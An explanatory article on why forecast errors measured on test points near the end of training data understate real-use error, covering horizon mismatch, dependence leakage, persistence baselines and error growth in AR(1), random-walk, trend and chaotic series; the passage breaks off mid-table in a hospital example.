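# Why test points close to the end of the training data make forecasts look too accurate

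## What does a held-out forecast error measure?

A forecasting model estimates a later value of some quantity from past ones. Electricity companies, shops, hospitals and weather services use such models and want to know how far off the forecasts tend to be. The standard way to find out is to build the model without some of the past data, have it forecast the withheld values, and average the errors. Most people read this average, called the held-out error, as an estimate of the error the model will make in use.

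Held-out error often underestimates the error a model will make in real use, commonly because the test data are close in time to the training data. The test may then be easier than the real forecasting task, or some of the answers may have leaked into the model.

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in order of time. The noon temperature in one town, noted every day for ten years, is a time series of about 3,650 values. Write $y_t$ for the value on day $t$. The forecast origin is the time of the latest observation the forecast may use, and the forecast horizon, $h$, is the number of time steps from there to the point being forecast. A forecast made on Monday evening for Thursday's temperature has Monday as its origin and a horizon of 3. (Some writers use "horizon" for the whole stretch of days up to $h$, so an error "at a 30-day horizon" can mean the error on the thirtieth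 day or the average over all thirty.)

A model's horizon of use is how far ahead people will rely on its forecasts in practice, and it depends on the user. A gardener deciding whether to cover the seedlings tonight needs tomorrow's temperature, while a gas supplier buying fuel a month ahead has a horizon of use of about 30 days. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the ideal as testing a method in the situations in which people will use it.

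The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. To get one number from many errors, forecasters often take the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast of $y_i$. Suppose the forecasts for three days are 12, 14 and 11 degrees and the thermometer shows 13, 11 and 11. The errors are 1, −3 and 0, their squares are 1, 9 and 0, and the mean squared error is 10/3, or about 3.3. The square root brings this back to degrees: a typical miss of about 1.8. Nearly all of it comes from the one bad day, because squaring weights large misses heavily.

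Temperature is forecastable at all because a warm day tends to follow a warm day. Autocorrelation puts a number on this. It is the correlation between values of one series a given number of steps apart, and the textbook section *Autocorrelation* gives the usual estimate for steps of length $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the series and $\bar y$ its mean. For daily temperature, $r_1$ is high. Once the seasonal pattern is removed, the correlation fades as the days get further apart, so a warm spell in early April is little help in predicting the temperature on a particular day in late May. The memory of the series is the number of steps after which values are nearly independent.

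Allowing for the season matters because raw temperature is not stationary, meaning that its statistical properties change over time. July and January, for example, have different averages. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses the strict definition of stationarity, which requires the joint distribution of the values in any window of consecutive points to stay the same as the window slides along the series. Seasons, trends, changes in variability and sudden jumps in level all violate this. Subtracting the normal temperature for each date leaves departures from normal that are much closer to stationary, though a warming climate still pulls them upward.

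### Keeping data back

A model's error on the data used to fit it is a poor guide to its error on new data, since a flexible enough model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. The simplest remedy is a holdout split. With ten years of temperatures, a forecaster might fit the model on the first eight years (the training set) and score it on the last two (the test set). The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* suggests a test set that is about a fifth of the data and at least as long as the longest forecast horizon needed.

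If the model receives no data after the end of the training set, it forecasts the first test day 1 step ahead, the second 2 steps ahead and the twentieth 20 steps ahead. The average error over twenty test days then mixes twenty horizons. According to *One-step forecasts on test data*, a section of the same textbook, errors usually grow with the horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues add that testing a single series this way gives only one error per horizon, and that the test period may fall on an unusual stretch such as the Christmas sales.

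K-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same data. It shuffles the observations, divides them into $K$ equal groups called folds, fits the model on all folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out. After $K$ rounds every observation has served as a test point exactly once. The estimate is the average over all of them:

$$CV = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\ \hat y(x_i;\,T_{-k(i)})\big).$$

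$L$ is the error measure, such as squared error, $x_i$ is the model's input for observation $i$, and $T_{-k(i)}$ is the data without the fold that contains $i$. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) calls this the most popular form of cross-validation and reports the usual advice to use 5 to 10 folds.

The procedure treats each left-out fold as the future and the remaining folds as the past. This works if the observations are independent, like the heights of a thousand unrelated adults. A left-out person is no more related to the other 999 than a new person would be, so on average the score equals the error on new people, apart from a small effect of training on slightly less data. Daily temperatures are not independent. If we shuffle the days before splitting them into folds, then when 10 March is in the test fold, 9 March and 11 March are usually in the training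 folds. The model can then fill in the missing day from the days on either side instead of forecasting it.

Cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of forecast error even when the data are correlated. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, showed that the estimate is unbiased if the left-out fold has the same statistical relation to the training folds as the future points have to the training data. Independent data meet this condition, and so do some correlated data. Take repeated measurements from fifty cities, where each city has its own persistent level. If the goal is to predict further measurements from the same cities under the same conditions, ordinary cross-validation is fine, because what the model has learned about each city helps it equally on the left-out points and the future points. If the goal is to predict a fifty-first city, or the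 same cities at another time when their levels have shifted, the estimate is biased. Rabinowicz and Rosset proved their result for squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any measure of error.

### Horizon and distance

How hard a test point is to forecast depends on both the forecast horizon and the training–test distance, which is the time between the test point and the nearest training point. Calling a test point "close to the training data" therefore doesn't settle how hard it is to forecast.

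Suppose someone fits a temperature model in January, leaves its parameters alone, and gives it the previous day's temperature every day for the rest of the year. In December the model is eleven months past its training data but still forecasting one day ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues, following older forecasting literature, call this updating the model, meaning that the fitted model receives new data as input. Recalibrating the model means fitting it again. Updating without frequent refitting is the norm for machine-learning models, partly because refitting takes a lot of computation.

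The two lengths come apart in both directions:

| What the model does | Forecast horizon (days) | Training–test distance (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on data to 31 January, forecasts 1 February from data to 31 January | 1 | 1 |
| Same model forecasts 1 December from data to 30 November | 1 | 304 |
| Same model forecasts 1 December from data to 31 January | 304 | 304 |
| Fitted on the whole year except 10 March, forecasts 10 March from data to 3 March | 7 | 1 |

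In real use, nobody has training data from after the forecast origin, so the distance is always at least as long as the horizon. In the last row the distance is shorter than the horizon, which means the model was trained on data that no forecaster could have had at the time. Whether those data improved its forecasts depends on the model, but the test no longer matches the conditions of real use.

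A test point can be far from the training data even when the forecast horizon is short. The textbook example *One-step forecasts on test data* fits an ARIMA model (a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors) to monthly spending on eating out in Australia, leaving out the last five years. It then forecasts those five years one month at a time, giving the model the actual figures up to each month without re-estimating its parameters. The forecasts miss by about 1 percent on average. The last test point is five years after the end of the training data, but its forecast is still only one month ahead. The 1 percent error is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy one month ahead, but almost no guide to accuracy five years ahead.

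Separately, one-step errors can gradually rise with distance from the training data if the habits behind the series change and the model becomes outdated. In a stationary series, these errors should stay about the same all year.

### Two faults under one phrase

Critics who say that a test set was "too close to the training data" may mean either of two things, and the cures differ.

Horizon mismatch means testing a forecast at shorter horizons than those at which it will be used. The score is then a valid estimate of the error at the shorter horizons, but not of the error in use. *Forecast Tests in MetrixND*, Itron's note on its own forecasting software, gives an example. A model that uses the previous period's value as an input is fitted on 100 observations and scored on the next 12. A forecaster at period 100 would have the actual value of period 100 to forecast period 101, but would have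 to use the forecast for period 101 to forecast period 102. The software's ordinary test statistics are calculated with the actual value instead, so all 12 errors are one-period-ahead errors, and Itron concedes that they "give no indication of how accuracy degrades for multi-period forecasts." A separate tool in the same package hides the later values and produces errors at every horizon.

One-step errors are a sound measure in themselves, and they avoid the confusion of averaging over twenty horizons. A 2013 post on R-bloggers recommends them and notes that people with machine-learning training compute them much more often than statisticians do. They become misleading when a reader takes them as an estimate of accuracy a month ahead.

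Dependence leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model through correlated or overlapping training data that would be unavailable in use. Suppose the forecaster shuffles ten years of temperatures into folds and tests the model on forecasts seven days ahead. The inputs for 10 March correctly stop at 3 March, but the training folds contain 8, 9, 11 and 12 March. If that week was unusually warm, a flexible model can learn this and use it to predict 10 March. The measured error is then too low even for a seven-day horizon. Yuval and Rosset's setting has a simple version of this, in which all measurements taken on the same day share a random effect. Random folds let the model learn a test day's effect from that day's other measurements, but the effect of a new day has not yet been observed.

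Dependence leakage is one kind of data leakage, which is the use during training of test data or anything else that will not be available when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected surveys from 17 scientific fields in which leakage had affected 329 papers. Those counts include all kinds of leakage, most of it unrelated to time. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

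One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether any forecaster could face the same task as the test. Anyone who forecasts one period ahead, every period, faces exactly the task behind the Itron statistics. No forecaster could face the task in the shuffled temperature test, which requires knowing next Tuesday's weather but not this Sunday's. The faults can also occur together, as when a brochure for a model that will forecast a month ahead reports a shuffled one-day-ahead score. Testing from many successive origins at the horizon of use (rolling-origin evaluation) addresses horizon mismatch. To limit dependence leakage, forecasters test on unbroken blocks of time and leave a gap between those blocks and the training data. A gap alone does not fix horizon mismatch if the model still receives the previous day's value.

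### Which model, and what data

Even a score free of both faults may belong to a different model from the one in use. K-fold cross-validation fits $K$ models, and the forecaster then usually discards them and fits another on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. They found the same for most popular ways of estimating error, including a plain split of the data. In a time series, the tested model and the one in use may also differ in whether they are refitted as new data comes in.

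A forecast's actual horizon also depends on when its input data become available. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics over the whole current day, so it can't run before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they read it the next morning, when it has become a same-day forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues classify this as leakage, but it is closer to horizon mismatch, because the score is accurate for someone who uses the forecast at midnight.

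To interpret a reported error, a reader therefore needs to know which model produced it, how far ahead the model was forecasting, and what data was available. The Australian figure of 1 percent is for a model fitted only once and forecasting one month ahead, with every earlier month's spending available. That figure is useful to a restaurant supplier who orders month by month, but almost useless to a restaurant owner about to sign a five-year lease.

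## Why are the points just after the training data easier to predict?

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to eight years of temperatures and, on the last day of the eighth year, uses it to forecast the whole ninth year. The forecasts for the first few days will usually be the most accurate. This is partly because the last known temperature still holds information about the days right after it, and partly because conditions a week after the training data ends tend to resemble conditions during training. For a simple enough series, we can easily calculate how fast the information in the last value runs out.

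### A series whose past fades

A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), is a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a random shock:

$$y_t = \varphi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Let $y_t$ be the difference between a town's temperature on day $t$ and the normal temperature for that date, so that its long-run mean is zero. The fraction $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1 here. If $\varphi$ is 0.9 and today is 10 degrees above normal, we expect tomorrow to be 9 degrees above normal and the day after to be 8.1 degrees above. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

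The series is stationary, so its variance, $\gamma$, is the same every day. Today's shock is uncorrelated with yesterday's value, so the variance of today's value is $\gamma = \varphi^2\gamma + \sigma^2$, which gives $\sigma^2 = \gamma(1-\varphi^2)$.

Now let the data stop on day $T$. Applying the rule twice gives $y_{T+2} = \varphi^2 y_T + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{T+1} + \varepsilon_{T+2}$, and applying it $h$ times gives

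$$y_{T+h} = \varphi^h y_T + \left(\varepsilon_{T+h} + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{T+h-1} + \dots + \varphi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}\right).$$

The forecaster knows $y_T$. The shocks in the bracket have not happened yet and average zero, so the forecast with the lowest mean squared error is $\varphi^h y_T$, and the bracket is the forecast error. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

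$$\text{MSE}(h) = \sigma^2\left(1+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2} = \gamma\left(1-\varphi^{2h}\right).$$

The lecture notes *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* give the same formula. The error grows with the horizon but levels off at the variance of the series (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

With $\varphi = 0.9$, the error is 0.19γ one step ahead, 0.65γ at five steps, 0.88γ at ten and 0.985γ at twenty, and it hardly changes after that. By then the forecast is almost zero, which means "normal for the date", and the last observation barely helps.

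Suppose the forecaster scores this model on the first ten points after the training data. The average error is

$$\frac{\gamma}{10}\sum_{h=1}^{10}\left(1-0.81^h\right) \approx 0.63\,\gamma.$$

If people use the model to forecast 50 steps ahead, their mean squared error will be almost exactly γ, so the test understates it by 37 percent. The gap is smaller in degrees: if departures from normal have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the typical miss is about 4.0 degrees in the test and 5.0 degrees in use.

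Horizon mismatch alone causes this, because no data leaked and the model is the true one with the true parameters. The ten test points were easier to predict than the fiftieth. A longer test window reduces the problem without removing it, since the first hundred points still average 0.96γ.

### Repeating the last value

The persistence forecast, also called the naive or no-change forecast, uses the last known value as the forecast for every later time, without any fitting. In the autoregression its error is $y_{T+h} - y_T$, the difference between two values with correlation $\varphi^h$, so its mean squared error is $2\gamma(1-\varphi^h)$. Meteorologists call an AR(1) with positive $\varphi$ "red noise", and *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere* (Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, 1994) uses it as a stand-in for the weather to study how persistence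 forecasts fail.

For $\varphi = 0.9$, in units of γ:

| Steps ahead | Best forecast | Persistence | Always forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1 |

One step ahead, repeating the last value (persistence) is nearly as good as the best possible forecast. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm split the persistence error at $h$ steps into a random part, $\gamma(1-\varphi^{2h})$, which no forecast can avoid, and a systematic part, $\gamma(1-\varphi^h)^2$, which comes from failing to shrink the forecast towards the mean. With $\varphi = 0.9$, the systematic part is $0.01\gamma$ at one step and $0.42\gamma$ at ten. Persistence does worse than always forecasting the mean once $\varphi^h$ drops below one half, which happens at the seventh step for this $\varphi$.

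The systematic part of the error also depends on the day the forecast starts. It vanishes when that day is at the mean, because there is no deviation to shrink. From a day two standard deviations out, the persistence error five steps ahead is 1.32γ, about twice the 0.65γ from a day at the mean. A short test that starts near the mean will therefore make persistence, and any model that has learned to imitate it, look more accurate than it is.

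In the one-step row, persistence has an error 80 percent lower than the mean forecast's. This shows only that the series changes slowly, but many reports would print it as an $R^2$ of 0.80, the share of variance explained, which looks like an achievement.

Weather forecasters guard against this by distinguishing accuracy from skill. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and outcome, and skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as persistence. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argued that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. A weighted mix of persistence and the long-run mean is more accurate than either alone, and Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if forecasters used the mix as their reference. In the autoregression,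 the best mix puts weight $\varphi^h$ on the last value and the rest on the mean. This is the best forecast derived above, so no model could have skill relative to it.

Even a perfect model can beat persistence only slightly at short horizons. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the best forecast cuts the persistence error by a fraction $(1-\varphi^h)/2$, which for $\varphi = 0.9$ is 5 percent at one step and 33 percent at ten. Northern Vermont University's teaching notes *The "Climatology" Technique* describe the same pattern in real weather. According to the notes, persistence is hard to beat over minutes to hours, forecasters often show skill from hours to a few days, and forecasts beyond ten days are generally no better than the long-run average for the date.

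Share prices are an extreme case because they behave almost like a random walk, an autoregression with $\varphi = 1$. A random walk has no fixed variance, and its forecast error keeps growing with the horizon. Persistence is the best forecast for a true random walk, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any model that appears to beat it has done so by chance.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested this on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They fitted five linear models and many neural networks on daily data from 2006 to September 2021, using interest rates, unemployment and market indicators as well as past prices, then forecast each next day's close until July 2025. Repeating the last close gave a typical error of 53.16 index points, about 0.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.997 between forecasts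 and outcomes. No model did better on average. The typical error was 54.63 points for the best linear model and 53.97 for the best network, averaged over 30 training runs. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten networks, the error was still slightly higher than from repeating the last close, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Without the persistence row, the same results would look like a success, since the neural network's forecasts have a correlation of 0.997 with the market. Sitaula and Opitz found that earlier work on stock prediction often left out this comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions*, a 2025 project, describes a similar mistake. Its price model came within 2 percent of the next day's close 75.52 percent of the time, but a closer look at the forecasts showed that the model had learned to repeat the current price. Simply using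 the current price as the forecast scored 76.56 percent.

Plots make these forecasts look even more accurate. If a persistence forecast is updated with each new value, its curve is the true curve shifted one step to the right, so it appears to follow the data closely. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, people notice the small horizontal distance between the curves, but the error is the vertical distance. They recommend plotting actual values against forecasts, without the time axis.

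Air pollution is a less extreme case than share prices, because the best models do beat persistence, though mostly further ahead. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, studied daily levels of airborne particles at one station in Elche, Spain. They first fitted XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, once and tested it on 2023. Its error was 23 to 30 percent below that of persistence at every horizon from one to seven days. Then they refitted the model every month from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on the following month. One day ahead, it was on average 19 percent worse than persistence, and it had no advantage in 34 of the 47 months. It was clearly better only from five days ahead, by 7 to 14 percent. A seasonal ARIMA model beat persistence by 3 percent one day ahead and by 20 percent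 six days ahead.

We would expect the growing advantage from the autoregression, since persistence gets worse faster than a forecast that shrinks towards the mean. It is harder to interpret why the two tests of XGBoost disagree. They cover different years, so 2023 may just have suited the model, and one station is little evidence.

*Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) applies the same check to forecasts of hourly smoke pollution in California, 6 to 24 hours ahead. It requires each model to beat a forecast that repeats the last observed concentration, so that accuracy due only to autocorrelation doesn't count in the model's favor.

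### Conditions have had little time to change

So far we have assumed that the rule generating the series stays fixed, but in real series it can change. A factory opens and a town's electricity demand jumps, or a hospital starts to admit patients it used to send elsewhere. Econometricians call a sudden change of this kind a structural break. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift, which also covers slow changes. A model's parameters are fitted to the training period, and they usually still suit the series in the days right after it, because the rule has had little time to change.

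Suppose each day brings a 1 in 500 chance of a break. A ten-day test then has only a 2 percent chance of containing one, while a model that stays in service for 250 days has a 39 percent chance of encountering one. Almost all ten-day tests will therefore produce an error estimate that leaves out the effect of breaks.

Slow change is harder to notice. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts in medical data, gives population ageing and evolving treatment guidelines as examples. A model's performance then declines gradually, and the hospital may not notice until somebody reviews the model. A test set drawn at random can also hide the decline because it mixes old and recent records.

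How much this matters depends on the series. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked a forecasting model's error on 16 series of processor and memory load in computers. The error stayed roughly constant in most series but rose gradually on five of the machines. Other series changed abruptly, and one of them later returned to roughly its original behaviour. A test right after training would have been a fair guide for the steady series but too optimistic for the others, and nobody could have told from the test by how much.

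### What changes when the model gets fresh values

A model that receives each new observation as it arrives, like the one for Australian spending on eating out, always forecasts one step ahead. In the stationary autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, such a model's error is 0.19γ on both the first test day and the three-hundredth, so being near the training data no longer makes a point easier to predict. This makes the test even more misleading for someone who needs forecasts 50 steps ahead, because every point is now as easy to predict as the first.

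Fresh values don't update the model's parameters, so forecasts still depend on conditions staying similar to those in the training data. Fresh values can also hide a change in conditions. Suppose the mean of the autoregression rises permanently by two standard deviations, but the model still assumes the old mean. Each one-step forecast is then too low by a tenth of the shift, because the model gets the other nine tenths from yesterday's value. After the initial jump, the one-step error rises from 0.19γ to 0.23γ. A forecast fifty steps ahead is close to the old mean, so it misses almost the entire shift, and its error rises from about γ to about 5γ. A forecaster who watches only one-step errors might attribute the small increase to chance and not notice that the long-range forecasts have become much worse.

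Hewamalage and colleagues point out that short-term dynamics may decide a forecast's accuracy one step ahead but may be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. So the method that is most accurate one step ahead may be the wrong choice for long-range forecasts.

A language model receives each new text as input even when its parameters are old, so an experiment with language models can isolate the effect of ageing parameters. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained one model once on news from January 2012 and updated another every month. They scored both on later months by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The gap widened with time, until the perplexity of the model trained once was about 30 percent higher.

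Madaan and colleagues also tried to anticipate the change by averaging earlier versions of a model or by extending the trend in its parameters. They tested these methods on news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs, and none consistently beat using the latest version. The latest version is a sensible choice because the near future tends to resemble the recent past. According to the researchers, the other methods did not consistently do better because, without strong assumptions, the future can differ arbitrarily from the past.

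A forecaster needs more than one test period to measure this kind of ageing. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) criticises earlier work that varied the training period but kept the same test period. That design shows whether newer training data help, but not whether a given model gets worse over time. To measure that, a forecaster can train models on several periods and test each one on every later period. Using several training periods guards against mistaking one odd year for a trend.

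### When the forecaster has to estimate φ

The formula $\gamma(1-\varphi^{2h})$ assumes that the forecaster knows $\varphi$ and the mean, and that neither changes. Real forecasters must estimate them, which adds error at every horizon. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, calculated how much. The table shows their results for $\varphi = 0.9$ and 20 observations, in units of the shock variance $\sigma^2$. The last column applies the persistence formula to the same series.

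| Steps ahead | Known parameters | Estimated parameters | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 3.62 |

Estimation raises the error by 17 percent one step ahead and by 37 percent four steps ahead. The first test points therefore overstate an estimated model's accuracy even more than the simple formula suggests. Persistence, which has nothing to estimate, forecasts more accurately than the correctly specified model at all four horizons. This may partly explain the S&P 500 results, where Sitaula and Opitz suspect that their linear models lost more from fitting noisy coefficients than they gained from the extra data.

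With so few observations, the estimate of $\varphi$ is occasionally far above 1, and raising it to the power $h$ produces an extreme forecast. Magnus and Pesaran proved that the mean squared error is finite only up to a horizon of $(n-3)/2$, rounded down, where $n$ is the number of observations. With 20 observations, that limit is eight steps. A ten-step test could still produce an ordinary-looking error because such estimates are rare, but the mean squared error it is meant to estimate is infinite.

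When $\varphi$ is zero, the points just after the training data are slightly harder to predict than later ones. The values are independent, so the last one doesn't help predict any later one. But the estimate of $\varphi$ will be slightly off zero, and this adds the most error one step ahead, because later forecasts use higher powers of the estimate, which are closer to zero. With 20 observations, Magnus and Pesaran found an error of 1.11 one step ahead and 1.05 four steps ahead.

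Most of this holds beyond the textbook case. Bao (2007), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Forecasts from the Stationary First-Order Autoregressive Model*, showed that, to a close approximation, the error with estimated parameters is the same whether or not the shocks follow a normal distribution. Estimating the parameters adds less error as the training data grow, but more as the model gets larger. *Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series* (2013) proves, for a wide class of series, that the error added one step ahead is proportional to the number of parameters.

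When $\varphi$ is close to 1, it can be better not to estimate it. *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)* (2004) works out the threshold where an estimated autoregression and the no-change forecast have the same expected squared error. This threshold depends on the forecast horizon, so the method that is better at one step may be worse at fifty.

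## How fast does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

In the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, the error levels off within about twenty steps. In some other series, it grows without limit, and in others it stays tiny for a while and then rises sharply. Estimating a one-year error from a one-week error therefore requires knowing which kind of series it is.

Levelling off is typical of stationary series. Suppose we write each value as a weighted sum of all past shocks, with weight $\psi_i$ on the shock from $i$ steps earlier. The best forecast misses only the $h$ shocks that have not happened yet, and Pollock, in *Forecasting*, gives a mean squared error for it of

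$$\text{MSE}(h) = \sigma^2\left(\psi_0^2+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right).$$

As $h$ grows, this sum approaches the variance of the series and never exceeds it. In the autoregression, $\psi_i = \varphi^i$, so the terms shrink quickly and the curve flattens early. The curve takes longer to flatten when the weights shrink slowly.

### Errors that keep growing

In a random walk the weights don't shrink at all. Each value is the previous one plus a shock, so $h$ steps later the series has moved by the sum of $h$ shocks, and

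$$\text{MSE}(h) = h\,\sigma^2.$$

The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows in proportion to $\sqrt h$. It is four times as large sixteen steps ahead as one step ahead. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* applies the rule to the Dow Jones index of American shares, where the series ends at 3830 and one-step errors have a standard deviation of 22 points. The range that should contain the next value 95 percent of the time runs from 3787 to 3873. For the value ten steps ahead, the range runs from 3694 to 3966, which is about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as wide.

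Many series also creep upward by some average amount per step, called the drift. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the formula would not change. In practice the forecaster estimates it from $T$ past steps, and the estimate has variance $\sigma^2/T$. The same mistake then enters the forecast at every future step, so after $h$ steps it has contributed $h^2\sigma^2/T$. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the total:

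$$\text{MSE}(h) = h\,\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{T}\right).$$

With 20 past steps, the mean squared error 16 steps ahead is 28.8σ², compared with 16σ² if the drift were known. When the horizon is as long as the history, not knowing the drift doubles the mean squared error.

A straight-line trend looks much like a random walk with drift on a chart, but it behaves differently. Here the series follows a fixed line, and each value misses the line by an independent amount with variance $\sigma^2$. Someone who knew the line could forecast a century ahead as accurately as a day ahead. Someone who has to estimate the line from $T$ points has a mean squared error of about

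$$\text{MSE}(h) \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{4}{T}+\frac{12h}{T^2}+\frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right).$$

The last term comes from error in the estimated slope. A small slope error has little effect near the data, but the forecast error it causes grows in proportion to the distance, so the squared error grows with $h^2$. With 20 points, the mean squared error averages about 1.3σ² over the next five steps and reaches 19σ² a hundred steps ahead. A test on only the first five steps would make the line look almost perfect.

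The table compares typical errors, each in units of the standard deviation of that series' own shocks. It assumes that the forecaster has 20 past observations when something has to be estimated, and that the autoregression's parameters are known.

| Steps ahead | Stationary autoregression (φ = 0.9) | Random walk | Random walk, estimated drift | Straight line, estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
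| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 4.4 |

The four series are almost equally hard to forecast one step ahead, but at a hundred steps the largest error is more than ten times the smallest. Their order of difficulty also changes, since the straight line is the easiest to forecast at 16 steps but not at 50.

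### Chaos

A random walk becomes unpredictable because new shocks keep arriving. A chaotic system follows an exact rule, but it becomes unpredictable even without shocks because small errors in the starting value multiply until the forecast is useless.

A simple example is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and so on. If somebody measures the starting value as 0.3001 instead, the forecast from the same rule is within 0.0002 of the true value after three steps and off by about 0.01 after seven. After twelve, the forecast is 0.15 and the true value is 0.55. The error has grown roughly 4,000-fold, an average of one doubling per step.

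The doubling has to stop eventually, because the error can't be larger than the range of the system. A simple curve for this uses $E(h)$, the error as a fraction of the level where it ends up, and $E_0$, the same fraction at the start:

$$E(h) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{E_0}-1\right)2^{-h}}.$$

If the starting error is 1 percent of the final level, the forecast error is 2 percent after one step, 7 percent after three, 24 percent after five, 56 percent after seven and 91 percent after ten. Testing only the first three steps would give an average error of about 4 percent, roughly a twentieth of the error at step ten. Unlike the random walk's error, this error grows fastest in the middle.

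If a forecast's error doubles at each step, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately adds only about 3.3 steps before the error reaches the same size, because an error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings.

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by about a week. Replacing a physics-based model with one that learns from past weather does not remove the limit on how far ahead forecasts are useful, because nobody can measure today's atmosphere exactly. Testing only the first two days of a forecast would not reveal the ten-day limit given in the Northern Vermont University notes.

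### Choosing the wrong curve

The formulas so far assume that the forecaster has the right kind of model. Clements and Hendry note that random walks with drift and straight-line trends can be hard to tell apart in real data, and work out what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong one.

Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to 100 observations of a series that is really a random walk with drift. One step ahead, the line's mean squared error is about 14 times that of the correct model, because the line ignores the last value, which helps a lot at short range. A hundred steps ahead, the last value matters much less, and the line's error is only 27 percent higher. A one-step test would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference for someone who needs long-range forecasts.

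The pattern reverses when forecasters use a random-walk model for a series that really follows a straight line. The random-walk model's mean squared error is about twice the correct model's one step ahead and nearly five times a hundred steps ahead. It does worse because it starts its forecast from the last value, including any random deviation from the line, and estimates the slope from only the first and last values.

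The error margins that forecasting software prints for long horizons don't solve this problem, because they come from the same formulas and assume the model is right. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations with growth of 2.5 percent per period and checked the margins for the estimated growth rate. When they fitted a straight line to a random walk, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51, so the reported uncertainty was about twelve times too small. When they fitted a random walk to a straight-line trend, it was about ten times too large.

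This leaves out structural breaks, which Clements and Hendry consider a likely main cause of forecast failure in economics. A break can change the curve, and no formula fitted to the earlier data allows for that.

### Two hospitals

Measured accuracy often falls less regularly than the formulas predict. In *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020) forecast daily patient arrivals at the emergency departments of two London hospitals. Using eight years of records, they tested forecasts one, three and seven days ahead over the last two years, moving the training window forward each day. The table gives the average size of the error, in patients per day, at Charing Cross Hospital, which averaged 106 arrivals a day.

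| Days ahead | Linear regression | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
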